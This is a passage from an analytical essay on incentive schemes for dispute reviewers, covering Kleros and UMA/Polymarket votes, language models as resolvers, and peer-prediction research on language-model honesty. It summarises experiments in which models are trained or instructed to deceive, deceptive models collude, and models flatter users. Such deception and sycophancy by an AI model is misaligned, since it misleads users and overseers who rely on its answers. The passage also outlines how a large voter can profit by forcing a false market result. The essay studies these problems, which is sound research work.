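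Lesaege and colleagues extend this argument to disputes, where they say the focal point is honesty and fairness. They concede that some questions have no answer that everybody would pick, but they argue that some answers will still seem more likely than others. They also argue that honest jurors will gain overall as long as they win more than they lose.

In June 2026, the legal scholars Horst Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel attacked this defence in *Guessing Is Not Judging*. They argue that most disputes have no focal point, because parties facing an obvious answer would settle and save the cost of a hearing.

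Polymarket's records suggest otherwise, at least for that market. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters decided that someone had proposed an outcome too early, and many of these cases probably had an obvious answer. In the rest, voters chose "yes" (25% of all votes), "no" (19%) or "unknown" (2%), but these figures don't show how many depended on interpretation. The settlement argument also fits Polymarket badly, because thousands of anonymous traders cannot negotiate a compromise and anyone willing to post a bond can start a dispute. It fits a freelancer and a client better, though even a client with a hopeless case may keep fighting if it costs little.

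Unclear wording is also hard to spot in advance. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked four language models to predict from the rules of a bet whether it would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes arise mainly from confusing events and conflicting reports, and much less from wording. But a rule can seem clear until something happens that its author did not foresee. For example, the word "accounts" in the charter may seem clear until a member asks for the drafts.

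Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel are more convincing when they argue that a focal point can be false. Under the payment rule, voters who expect a shared prejudice or misreading to prevail do best to vote for it, and the result can be both stable and wrong. A theorem by Lesaege and colleagues supports this argument. It covers a version of Kleros in which jurors rank the possible outcomes, and shows that, under certain assumptions, a juror does best to rank them by their chance of winning. A juror who thinks the ruling on the draft accounts is wrong, but expects the others to uphold it, should therefore put "faithful" first.

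The focal answer may also depend on whom you ask. Schelling's example is where to meet a stranger in New York without prior arrangement. Lesaege and colleagues say the usual answer is noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, while Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel suggest noon in Times Square.

Honest jurors can also split their votes when a question has several reasonable answers. In Kleros, the option with the most votes currently wins. Lesaege and colleagues imagine jurors choosing whether to give a contractor another seven, eight or nine days, or to rule against him outright. Honest jurors might divide their votes among the three extensions, which makes ruling against him stand out as the option to coordinate on. The same could happen with a charter clause that has three similar readings and one very different one.

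Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel also argue that even a correct guess is not a judgment, because arbitrators weigh reasons and give them, while these jurors predict what others will choose. Their practical concern is whether such decisions qualify as arbitral awards, which are enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions. But they draw the contrast between arbitrators and jurors too sharply. If a juror expects her colleagues to read a contract carefully, the best way to predict their verdict may be to read it carefully herself. The difference matters when she reads the contract differently from her colleagues, because a Kleros juror, unlike a judge, usually has to pay for dissenting.

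Secret ballots also don't stop voters from conferring. UMA's voters discuss disputes in an online chatroom, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025). Discussion may expose bad arguments, but it also lets people agree on an answer before they vote. Lesaege and colleagues admit that they cannot prevent jurors from communicating. They rely partly on appeals, since a juror cannot confer with appeal jurors whom the system has not yet drawn.

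### A suit, a mineral deal and 32 bitcoins

Kleros had decided more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, according to Ast and colleagues. UMA's cases involve far more money. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed Polymarket events up to October 2025, with about $972 million in total trading volume. Volume counts every purchase and sale, so less than that depended on the rulings. Disputes have since become much more common. Outlook Money reported in May 2026 that votes had settled 230 contracts with over $1 billion in volume in April, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. The system was still in use in December, when a contract about bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's unknown creator went to final review after two challenges, as EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports.

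The clearest failure involved a contract, with about $7 million in volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. Liu and colleagues say that public evidence showed no qualifying agreement, yet someone proposed "yes" and voters upheld it despite a challenge. Polymarket called this an "unprecedented" attack by a large UMA holder.

A larger dispute that summer was over whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Traders had bet over $200 million on the question. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others objected that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. UMA's voters decided "no". Traders complained of concentrated power and subjective interpretation, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation. Unlike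 in the mineral case, reasonable people could disagree about the correct answer.

The same kind of problem came up in June 2026, in a dispute over whether an interim peace agreement with Iran could satisfy a Polymarket contract that required a "permanent" one (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

That month, voters also had to decide whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. It had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket then stated on the contract's page that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market despite backlash* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to "no".

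That margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts tokens rather than people and the voters had a financial reason to agree. It is also larger than voters would normally produce if they read a hard question independently. On the charter panel, honest reviewers split about 90 to 10 on a faithful ruling and 70 to 30 on an unfaithful one. Near-unanimity suggests either that the question was easy or that voters had something to coordinate on, and Polymarket's note gave them an obvious focal point. One trader argued that the note left UMA's voters no choice, because they had to apply the rules as Polymarket wrote them. The vote may therefore have settled what the amended rules required, while traders were still arguing about whether Polymarket could amend them after people had bet.

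### Paying jurors who do not care who wins

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2023), ask whether payments based on majority agreement could work if jurors cared only about money and effort. In their model, each question has a correct answer that nobody can observe. A juror chooses how hard to work and then whether to vote for or against her own conclusion. Working harder makes well-informed jurors more accurate and misinformed jurors less accurate. For example, a reviewer trained in a mistaken doctrine might apply it more consistently the more carefully she reads.

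Let Q be the extra payment a juror expects for voting for the correct answer instead of the wrong one, measured in units of effort. In the paper's main example, a well-informed juror who makes an effort of x reaches the correct conclusion with probability

1 − e^(−x)/2.

Her accuracy starts at 50%, and each further unit of effort raises it by less than the one before. If Q is 2 or less, she does best to make no effort. If Q is higher, she works until her accuracy reaches 1 − 1/Q, which is 67% when Q is 3 and 90% when Q is 10.

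But Q depends on the other jurors and is zero if none of them makes an effort, so making no effort is an equilibrium under any payment rule of this type, as it was under the schemes described earlier. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also prove that for every equilibrium in which the correct answer usually wins, there is another, with all votes swapped, in which the wrong answer wins just as often.

In the good equilibrium, misinformed jurors learn from past results that their conclusions tend to lose, so they vote against what they believe. Their votes are then mostly correct but not honest, which is enough in this model because only the majority has to be correct.

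To see which equilibrium jurors would reach, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds. The jurors began by making some effort and voting honestly, then adjusted to how the others had voted. When rewards were too small, the verdicts were mostly random. When rewards were above a threshold, the majority was usually right if enough jurors were well informed, and usually wrong if too few were. Low initial effort also led to random verdicts. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also calculated the smallest payments that could keep 75% of jurors voting for the correct answer, but with these payments the simulated jurors often drifted back to making no effort.

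Caragiannis and Schwartzbach think real jurors are usually well informed on average. That may be true when jurors judge the quality of a website, but assuming it when they interpret a contested clause in a charter presupposes much of what the association wants to find out. If the jurors share a misconception, larger rewards would make the panel more reliably wrong.

### Voters with money on the result

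That model also assumes that jurors do not care about the verdict, which is often false on Polymarket. The Defiant (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. Finance Magnates reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that the people who rule on disputed bets are often the same people who placed them. Voting power is also concentrated. In most disputes the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes, and Outlook Money reports that nine wallets cast about half of all votes over three years. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

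A voter who has bet on the outcome can profit from a false result even if honest voting would earn her a reward. When the true outcome becomes clear, shares in the losing side may cost almost nothing. Someone with enough votes can buy those shares, vote for the false outcome and redeem the shares at full value. Attackers who succeed avoid UMA's penalty, because it falls on voters in the minority. Their tokens may lose value if people stop trusting the system, but that loss has no fixed relation to what they gain from a particular bet.

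In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a second tier of review to make such attacks unprofitable. Voters would commit stake to each dispute, and a vote could go ahead only if the 65% of stake needed to win was worth at least as much as a false result could earn its supporters. If the possible gain was $6.5 million, for example, the vote would need at least $10 million in stake. When they applied this test to about 3,000 past disputes, they found that 24 would have needed more stake than UMA's voters had available.

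After the vote, the bet would pay out immediately, but the voters' stake would stay locked for a period such as 48 hours. During that time, anyone who thought the result was wrong could post a bond and ask a trusted authority to review it. If the authority agreed, the payout would stand, but the voters behind the false result would lose their stake, and part of it would compensate the traders who lost money. In simulations, total rewards of $480 or less attracted enough voters for 99% of the disputes that passed the test, even if checking the facts took about 20 minutes.

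This would address the mineral dispute better than the suit dispute. Liu and colleagues assume that every case has a definite correct answer and that the authority will find it. They exclude ambiguous contracts, citing the suit and the bitcoin sale as examples, because they see no fair way to punish a voter when the rules allow more than one answer. They also assume that every voter has checked the evidence, so the model does not cover reviewers who copy an easy answer without reading the evidence.

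For the charter panel, a second tier would work like the trusted spot checks discussed earlier, except that the authority would check only appealed cases. Reviewers would then have a reason to predict the authority's verdict as well as their colleagues'. This would help if the authority read the charter well, but if it belonged to one of the two schools of interpretation, reviewers would learn to vote for that school's reading.

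### Language models as resolvers

Language models can now do some of the resolver's work. According to Kota, UMA's OOTruthBot is right about 90% of the time and costs roughly half a cent per question. Ast and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI would probably not replace crowdsourced juries in the foreseeable future, because many cases depend on context, intentions and emotions.

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce UMA's results. They gave five models web access, told them to use only information from before the decision, and asked them to settle 259 disputed bets. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, matching UMA in 232 cases, or 89.6%. They treat UMA's outcome as ground truth, but a model that matched UMA in the mineral dispute would have been wrong. An agreement rate of 89.6% means only that the model's accuracy is within 10.4 percentage points of UMA's. If UMA were right in 60%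 of these cases, the model could be right in about 50% to 70%.

Some of the 259 cases may also have been easy. A bet goes to a vote only after a second challenge, but in the typical history that Wen and colleagues give, a single challenge leads to a new proposal and then a settlement. In cases like that, the model may have matched an answer that nobody still disputed.

Combining models helps only a little. Kota gave three models, now at least a year old, the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market whose staff settle bets. A vote weighted by confidence matched Kalshi's results 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. The models' errors were substantially correlated (coefficients of 0.53 to 0.69). When the models debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident models led others to change correct answers. Kota suggests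 settling a question automatically only if all the models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. That rule covered 47% of the questions and matched Kalshi's decisions on 97.9% of them.

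## Scoring language models by one another's answers

An AI reviewer can write a page explaining why a ruling departs from the charter, which tells the association much more than a one-word verdict. But most of the mechanisms so far count matching reports, and two written opinions almost never match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead use a language model to measure how much one answer reveals about another.

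### How one text helps to predict another

The method takes two participants' answers to the same question and calls one the source and the other the target. A separate language model, the expert, reads the question and calculates how likely it would be to produce the target's exact text. It does this once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

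Each participant takes turns as source and target, and its final score is its average score as a source. Before each prediction, the expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, from which it can learn how the target tends to answer.

The formula also works for one-word reports. On the charter panel, a reviewer who reports a departure raises the predicted chance that her peer reports one from 22% to 48%. With natural logarithms, she scores 0.78 if the peer reports one and −0.41 if not. If she has found a departure, her expected score is 0.17 for reporting it and −0.15 for hiding it. An honest reviewer averages 0.050 nats, equal to the 0.072 bits of Shannon information given earlier.

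In their first theorem, Qiu and colleagues assume that participants and experts share a prior over everyone's undistorted answers. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof again applies the data processing inequality to the mutual information between answers. The experts can also receive scores, under a proper scoring rule.

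Developers train models on different data, so the assumption that models share a prior is hard to defend. The second theorem gives every participant and expert its own prior, drawn from one population with limits on how much priors can differ. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a participant could gain only a little by lying. Suppose, for example, that one reviewer's report changes the probability of another's by a factor of at most 2.2, and that priors differ by a factor of at most 2. To keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability, the theorem requires about 950 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same formula gives over a million. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the experiments used only a handful of models, so the theorem does little to support their results.

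Giving the expert access to the question can stop participants from scoring well by using a superficial shared signal. Suppose every participant reports a departure whenever a ruling is longer than two pages. If the expert infers this rule from the earlier examples, it can predict the target's report from the ruling alone, so the source adds nothing and scores zero. Otherwise, the source scores 0.69, almost 14 times an honest reader's average. A more capable expert is better at preventing this, but one that can judge the ruling itself can also predict honest reports, so honest participants score almost nothing too.

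### Small experts and deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. The questions came from existing tests with known answers. The researchers kept these answers out of the scoring and used them only to check the results.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they had four copies of the original model answer each question, with one copy instructed to deceive, and used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score the answers. They used these scores to build 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers, then trained the damaged model to prefer the better ones. It regained most of its lost accuracy. Training on ratings from a judge model that simply scored each answer from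 1 to 10 worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

In other experiments, they instructed some copies of a model to be honest and others to be deceptive, then tested how well the scores distinguished the two groups. A model used as a judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

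Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone hardly needs a witness, but a weaker juror has to rely on one, so an honest witness helps a lot and a lying one does a lot of harm. The pattern does not always hold. A Qwen expert with 3 billion parameters scored the honest answer higher on only 44% of questions when the participants were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, while a 7-billion expert with 1.5-billion participants did so on 81%.

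An honest answer can also be wrong, and the scores were much worse at detecting errors. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
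| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that can't explain why the correlation turns negative with larger experts. When they averaged over whole subjects, the correlation was 0.50 overall and at least 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Interpreting a charter probably has more in common with the humanities than with physics. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so the association would still need some cases whose answers it already knows.

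Most of the deceptive models were told to write false but convincing answers, and a model that deceived without such instructions might do so differently. It is somewhat reassuring that the results were similar for MisleadLM, which learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems, which mainly concern participants who deceive on their own, do not cover collusion. In an appendix, they varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest models, but deceivers outscored honest models when at least half of the group was deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a deceiver could generally still raise its score by switching to honesty, even when the other deceivers did not switch. However, the deceptive models had only received the same instruction,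 and models that agreed on a common lie would be a harder test.

### Reward or measurement

The reviewers on the charter panel know how the association pays them and can choose their reports to increase their pay. For a language model, a score works as an incentive only if developers train the model on it, or if the model has information about the score and selects answers to maximise it. Otherwise the score is only a measurement, and the equilibrium theorems give no reason to expect honest models to score higher. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and only experiments can show whether honest models do score higher.

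Their tests of unmodified models provide evidence of this kind. That evidence might not hold if the score were used for training, because a model could discover ways of raising the score that the unmodified models never tried. The experiment with the damaged model is more relevant to training, but it used one fixed set of answer pairs, so it doesn't show what would happen after many rounds.

Training also differs from choosing a strategy because a training algorithm makes many small changes that raise the score. These changes may lead to an uninformative equilibrium even if honesty scores higher.

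What counts as a signal is also less clear for a model than for a person. Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark used the answer a model gives consistently to neutrally worded questions. Qiu and colleagues use the answer a model would give if it did not distort its answer. Either answer could be wrong, and we can't tell from either whether the model examined the case or repeated something from its training data.

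### The truth serum as a cure for flattery

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. An AI reviewer might do the same by deferring to a confidently written ruling. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) try to reduce sycophancy by using the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward.

A model receives a true-or-false question together with a user's opinion and responds 64 times. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of "true" answers. The reward is the equally weighted sum of Prelec's information score and his prediction score, with the 64 responses serving as the population. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

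Suppose the user believes the statement is true, and 40 of the 64 responses agree. The other 24, or 37.5%, answer "false". If the geometric mean of the forecasts was 25% for "false" and 74% for "true", the information score is 0.41 for the "false" responses and −0.17 for the "true" ones. The reward is therefore higher for the minority of responses that disagreed with the user.

In their theorems, Mytsyk and colleagues treat each honest answer as a random draw from the model's belief, meaning the distribution of answers it learned in training. A sycophantic response repeats the user's view regardless of the draw. They prove that the reward elicits accurate predictions, and that in a large group a sycophantic answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one. This holds even if some of the other responses are sycophantic, as long as the predictions account for them. If the group in the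 example had forecast 50% for each answer, agreeing with the user would have earned 0.22 and disagreeing −0.29. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise early in training, before the predictions became accurate, which happened in most of their runs. They don't prove that training will eventually reduce sycophancy.

They measured sycophancy by how often the model's answer changed when they added the user's opinion. For SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, this fell from 23% to 4% on 100 test questions, and accuracy with the user's opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. They also tried other rewards (changes in percentage points):

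| Reward | Answers that change | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Witkowski and Parkes's method | +11 | −13 |

The truth serum did about as well as training on the correct answers. The prediction score alone did almost as well, even though it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. The theory can't explain this, but Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have helped, because it described a reward the model would earn for answers more common than expected. The two methods that give higher rewards for rare answers reduced sycophancy, while Witkowski and Parkes's method, which has a stronger guarantee for small groups, did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the higher reward for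 rare answers explains this difference, but they ran each experiment only once.

The effect was also weaker on the four other models. Three showed no significant change on the true-or-false questions. The fourth, Phi-3, improved on one of two prompts, but it eventually gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. The researchers had to use the correct answers to pick a version from before that point. In longer conversations, all five models resisted pressure for more turns on average, and the increase was significant for three of them.

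When correct answers are available, simpler training works at least as well. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled examples reduced the share of changed answers to 1%, with about one-eightieth of the computation. The truth serum can only bring a model's answers closer to its belief. Mytsyk and colleagues note that if the belief is wrong, the reward will preserve the error.

### Copies of one model as peers

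Copies of a single model solve one old problem of peer prediction, because they automatically share a prior and nobody needs to know what it is. The usual test for an equilibrium checks whether one agent can gain by changing strategy alone, but developers who update a model change all its copies at once. It is therefore more important to check whether the copies would score higher if they all switched to another strategy together.

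Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, no shared rule for turning beliefs into answers can earn a higher information score than honesty. But the score is the same if everyone gives the opposite of their honest answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which applies the determinant-based payment to language models, has the same limitation. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the fact that models start out mostly honest and would score lower while moving from honest answers to inverted ones.

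A group can also get stuck. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict this with certainty, they all earn zero. No response then scores above average, so training has nothing to reinforce. Something close to this happened in two of their runs.

Comparing copies' answers also reveals little about anything outside the model. The answers differ only because the software picks words with some randomness, so a second answer reveals more about the model's belief but adds no new evidence about the charter. If a model reads a clause correctly 40% of the time, the majority of 64 answers has only about a 4% chance of being right, and adding more copies would make the wrong reading look more certain.

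Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, as the section on latent-truth models explained. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions from one model. Choosing by consensus across different models was more accurate than choosing that model's most frequent answer, and the paper attributes this to less overlap in the different models' errors.

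*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses different models, three small ones from different developers. The models answer mathematics problems in turn, and the last one sees all the earlier answers. Feng and colleagues then use a formula like Qiu and colleagues' to calculate how much each earlier answer helps to predict the last one. Oddly, they train each model most strongly on its own answers that helped least, so that models that already agree with the group change less. Accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average, depending on the test. In mathematics, a final answer that draws on several attempts is often better than any one of them, but that is less certain for a disputed clause. Discussion can also make models confident in false claims, as sometimes happened to groups of small language models in *Network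 Topology Does Not Matter* (2026).

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model instead of separate participants. The model is pretrained, meaning that it has learned from large amounts of text but has not been trained further as an assistant. It labels a set of statements as true or false, and the method looks for labels that the model can predict from one another.

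Their measure of this, mutual predictability, is the sum over all statements of

log P(this label | this statement, all the other statements and their labels).

If the labels follow a concept that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, each label is easy to guess from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to guess, so Wen and colleagues multiply the sum by a constant and subtract the number of contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. For the charter, a contradiction would be accepting both "this ruling is faithful" and "this ruling departs from the charter".

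Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts by giving about eight statements random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label that best fits the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score improves, and occasionally when it doesn't, to avoid settling too early on a poor set of labels. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

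On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models trained on these labels were 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. When checking school mathematics problems, they were 77.0% accurate, compared with 78.1%. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, they reached 68.0%, while models trained on individual people's choices reached 65.5%. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its overall scores matched those of an assistant trained with human labels, but it was worse at mathematics and coding.

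Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, show that these results are less surprising than they seem. Giving the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between untrained performance and prompting with correct labels, probably only because the examples made the task clearer. A simple method that reuses the model's own predictions as examples and removes contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. On TruthfulQA, the consistency check also used the correct answers to decide which labels had to match, so some information about those answers leaked into the labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original algorithm on pairs of responses, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and nobody could have known when to stop it without known answers.

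### The most salient feature

The main objection to mutual predictability is that truth is only one of many concepts that could make labels easy to predict. Wen and colleagues tested their method on pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they defined that poem as the better one. The method did no better than chance, because nothing led the model to connect the sun with quality. The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, and if another concept is more salient than truth, it may find that one instead.

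In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with several related methods, though not with Wen and colleagues' own algorithm. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features were less salient to the models. In a task that involved judging whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

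For the charter, the most salient feature might be the tone of a ruling or the school of interpretation that dominates the model's training data. A set of labels that followed one school throughout would be coherent and easy to predict, and it would pass the consistency check.

The methods could also work poorly when departures are rare. Canavan and colleagues trained them on sets of computer scripts, at least 99% of which were safe, then tested whether they could tell malicious scripts from safe ones. Given one script of each kind, no method that worked without labels ranked them correctly more than 75% of the time. The methods' confidence was also about as high for political opinions as for mathematics, so they might give a confident verdict on a clause with no determinate answer.

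Combining several methods or adding labels for easier questions helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to check the results against.

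## What a correct legal reading is, and what court records can show

Anyone who uses anchor cases or benchmarks assumes that each question has a correct answer. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reading of a legal text correct. If "the accounts" in the charter include drafts, the value of the reviewers' agreement depends on what makes that reading correct.

### What could make a reading correct

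The meaning of "the accounts" could be a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone now thinks, such as what the founders had in mind or what the phrase ordinarily meant when they signed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that the correct reading is the one that best fits and morally justifies the community's legal record, and that even hard cases almost always have one. On all these views, agreement among the reviewers is evidence that a reading is correct. It is good evidence if they do better than chance and make their mistakes independently, but the whole panel can still be wrong.

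The correct reading could instead be whatever the charter's interpreters have settled on. If members, officers and auditors have all taken "the accounts" to mean the signed accounts for forty years, that may be what the phrase now means in this association. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* cites Brian Bix's argument that if law is a matter of social fact, a consensus among judges on how to decide cases constitutes the law, so they cannot nearly all be wrong at once. On this view, agreement is part of what makes a reading correct, but only if it extends across the whole community of interpreters. Five reviewers are a sample of that community, so their agreement is just evidence of its practice, and weak evidence if the association recruited all five from one school.

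The charter may also give no unique answer. It might require "reasonable notice" of meetings, with nothing in the text, its history or past practice to decide between ten days and fourteen. Agreement on fourteen days would then not be evidence that this is the one correct reading, nor would it help make it correct. Output agreement would still reward it. If 70% of a large panel uses the fourteen-day reading in its reports and 30% uses the ten-day one, then on rulings where the difference matters, the first group averages 0.70 points and the second 0.30, even though their work is equally good.

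Consistency may still be worth paying for because, as Fischman points out, people can plan if they can predict decisions, and treating like cases differently seems unjust. But an association that paid for consistency for these reasons would be making a rule about notice, since none existed.

A single charter can contain clauses of all three sorts, so a payment formula that suits one clause may be wrong for the next.

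Even if settled practice determines what a clause means, a majority can get a particular case wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with a game in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The players first keep score themselves, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer still has to apply the rule that the players applied, so if he awards a goal when the ball never crossed the line, his ruling is both final and wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says, so no ruling can be mistaken. If a scorer often ignores the rule and the players accept his rulings, they end up playing a different game.

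In the same way, even if practice settles what "the accounts" means, the AI interpreter or a majority of the panel could still misapply that meaning to a particular set of papers. If the majority vote also determines everyone's pay, as in the token-based courts, reviewers have a financial reason to treat their task as a game of scorer's discretion, in which the right answer is whatever the majority says it is.

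### Convention or conviction

Dworkin distinguished two kinds of agreement. People agree by convention if the others' agreement is an essential part of each person's reason, as when drivers in France keep to the right because other drivers do. People agree by independent conviction if each would hold the view even if the others did not. For example, almost everyone thinks torture is wrong, but hardly anyone would give other people's opinion as the reason. Dworkin used the distinction to argue that lawyers can agree widely about how to read statutes without their law resting on a convention.

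Votes alone do not show which kind of agreement a panel has. Suppose the reviewers on one panel each read the charter for themselves and report their conclusions. The reviewers on a second panel each ask how interpreters of the charter normally treat such a ruling, because they believe this practice determines whether a ruling is correct. If rulings depart from the text as often as they depart from the practice, and both panels make independent errors at the same rates, their votes will show the same pattern of agreement.

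On average, every combination of reports will then be equally frequent on both panels, so a Dawid-Skene model would estimate the same accuracy for both, even though one panel's accuracy would be about the text and the other's about the practice.

The panels differ in how their members would respond if everyone else changed their minds. If interpreters began to treat drafts as accounts, a reviewer on the second panel would have to do the same, because the practice she was reporting would have changed. A reviewer on the first panel would not have to, though she might take the change as a sign that she had missed something. Since both might change their votes, even a long record of votes might not be enough to distinguish the panels. Written reasons would help more, provided the reviewers gave their real ones.

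Payment can also change why reviewers agree. A reviewer may have reported her own conviction before, but her pay now depends on how her report compares with her colleagues' reports. If she begins to choose her reports to earn more, the panel's agreement becomes partly conventional, even if the votes look the same as before.

### Equally qualified lawyers who disagree

How much should it matter to a reviewer that an equally competent colleague reads the charter differently? *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law* (Houghton, 2025) considers experts who disagree about whether bicycles are vehicles under a statute that reads "No vehicles in the park". Most judges and lawyers in this position stick to their own view, but Houghton argues that they should be humbler.

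Houghton counts legal experts as peers if they are about equally rational, have access to the same sources and infer the law from them. Most judges, practising lawyers and legal academics are therefore peers, including textualists, who rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, and intentionalists, who rely on what the lawmakers meant.

Houghton's argument rests on three principles. An expert must consider all the evidence she may legitimately use. She may not use anything that is itself in dispute, because "my colleague is wrong about drafts, since drafts don't count" begs the question. The number of peers on each side is legitimate evidence. Houghton concludes that disagreement among peers should always change an expert's beliefs to some extent. The expert should adjust her confidence if support is uneven and suspend belief if it is evenly balanced, in which case a judge has discretion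 to settle the point.

The legal scholars William Baude and Ryan Doerfler take the opposite view, that a judge should give much more weight to colleagues who share her method of interpretation. They argue that a textualist already knows intentionalists look at different materials, so she learns little when one of them reaches a different result. Houghton replies that a physicist who believes in general relativity and one who favours quantum mechanics also give weight to different evidence, yet they still count as peers.

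Baude and Doerfler are right that a reviewer's report adds no new information about the ruling if everyone can predict it from her school. That is why the surprisingly popular rule could get no information from two schools that knew each other's views. But a disagreement that everyone expected can still be a good reason for doubt, and Houghton seems more convincing on that point. The number of peers on each side is harder to interpret, because twenty lawyers who learned a reading from the same teacher do not provide twenty separate pieces of evidence.

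Humility also creates a problem for the panel. If reviewers adjust their views toward their colleagues' before reporting, each report will contain some of the others' opinions, and an association that assumes the reports are independent will count those opinions several times. It would do better to collect the reports first and adjust for disagreement when it combines them. If a reviewer already knows that her peers are evenly split, her honest answer is "I don't know", but the association allows only two reports and that isn't one of them.

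### What judges' decision rates reveal

Fischman asks what an outsider can learn about a court without first choosing a theory of law, and defines three quantities. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require a unique result. Error is the share of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires.

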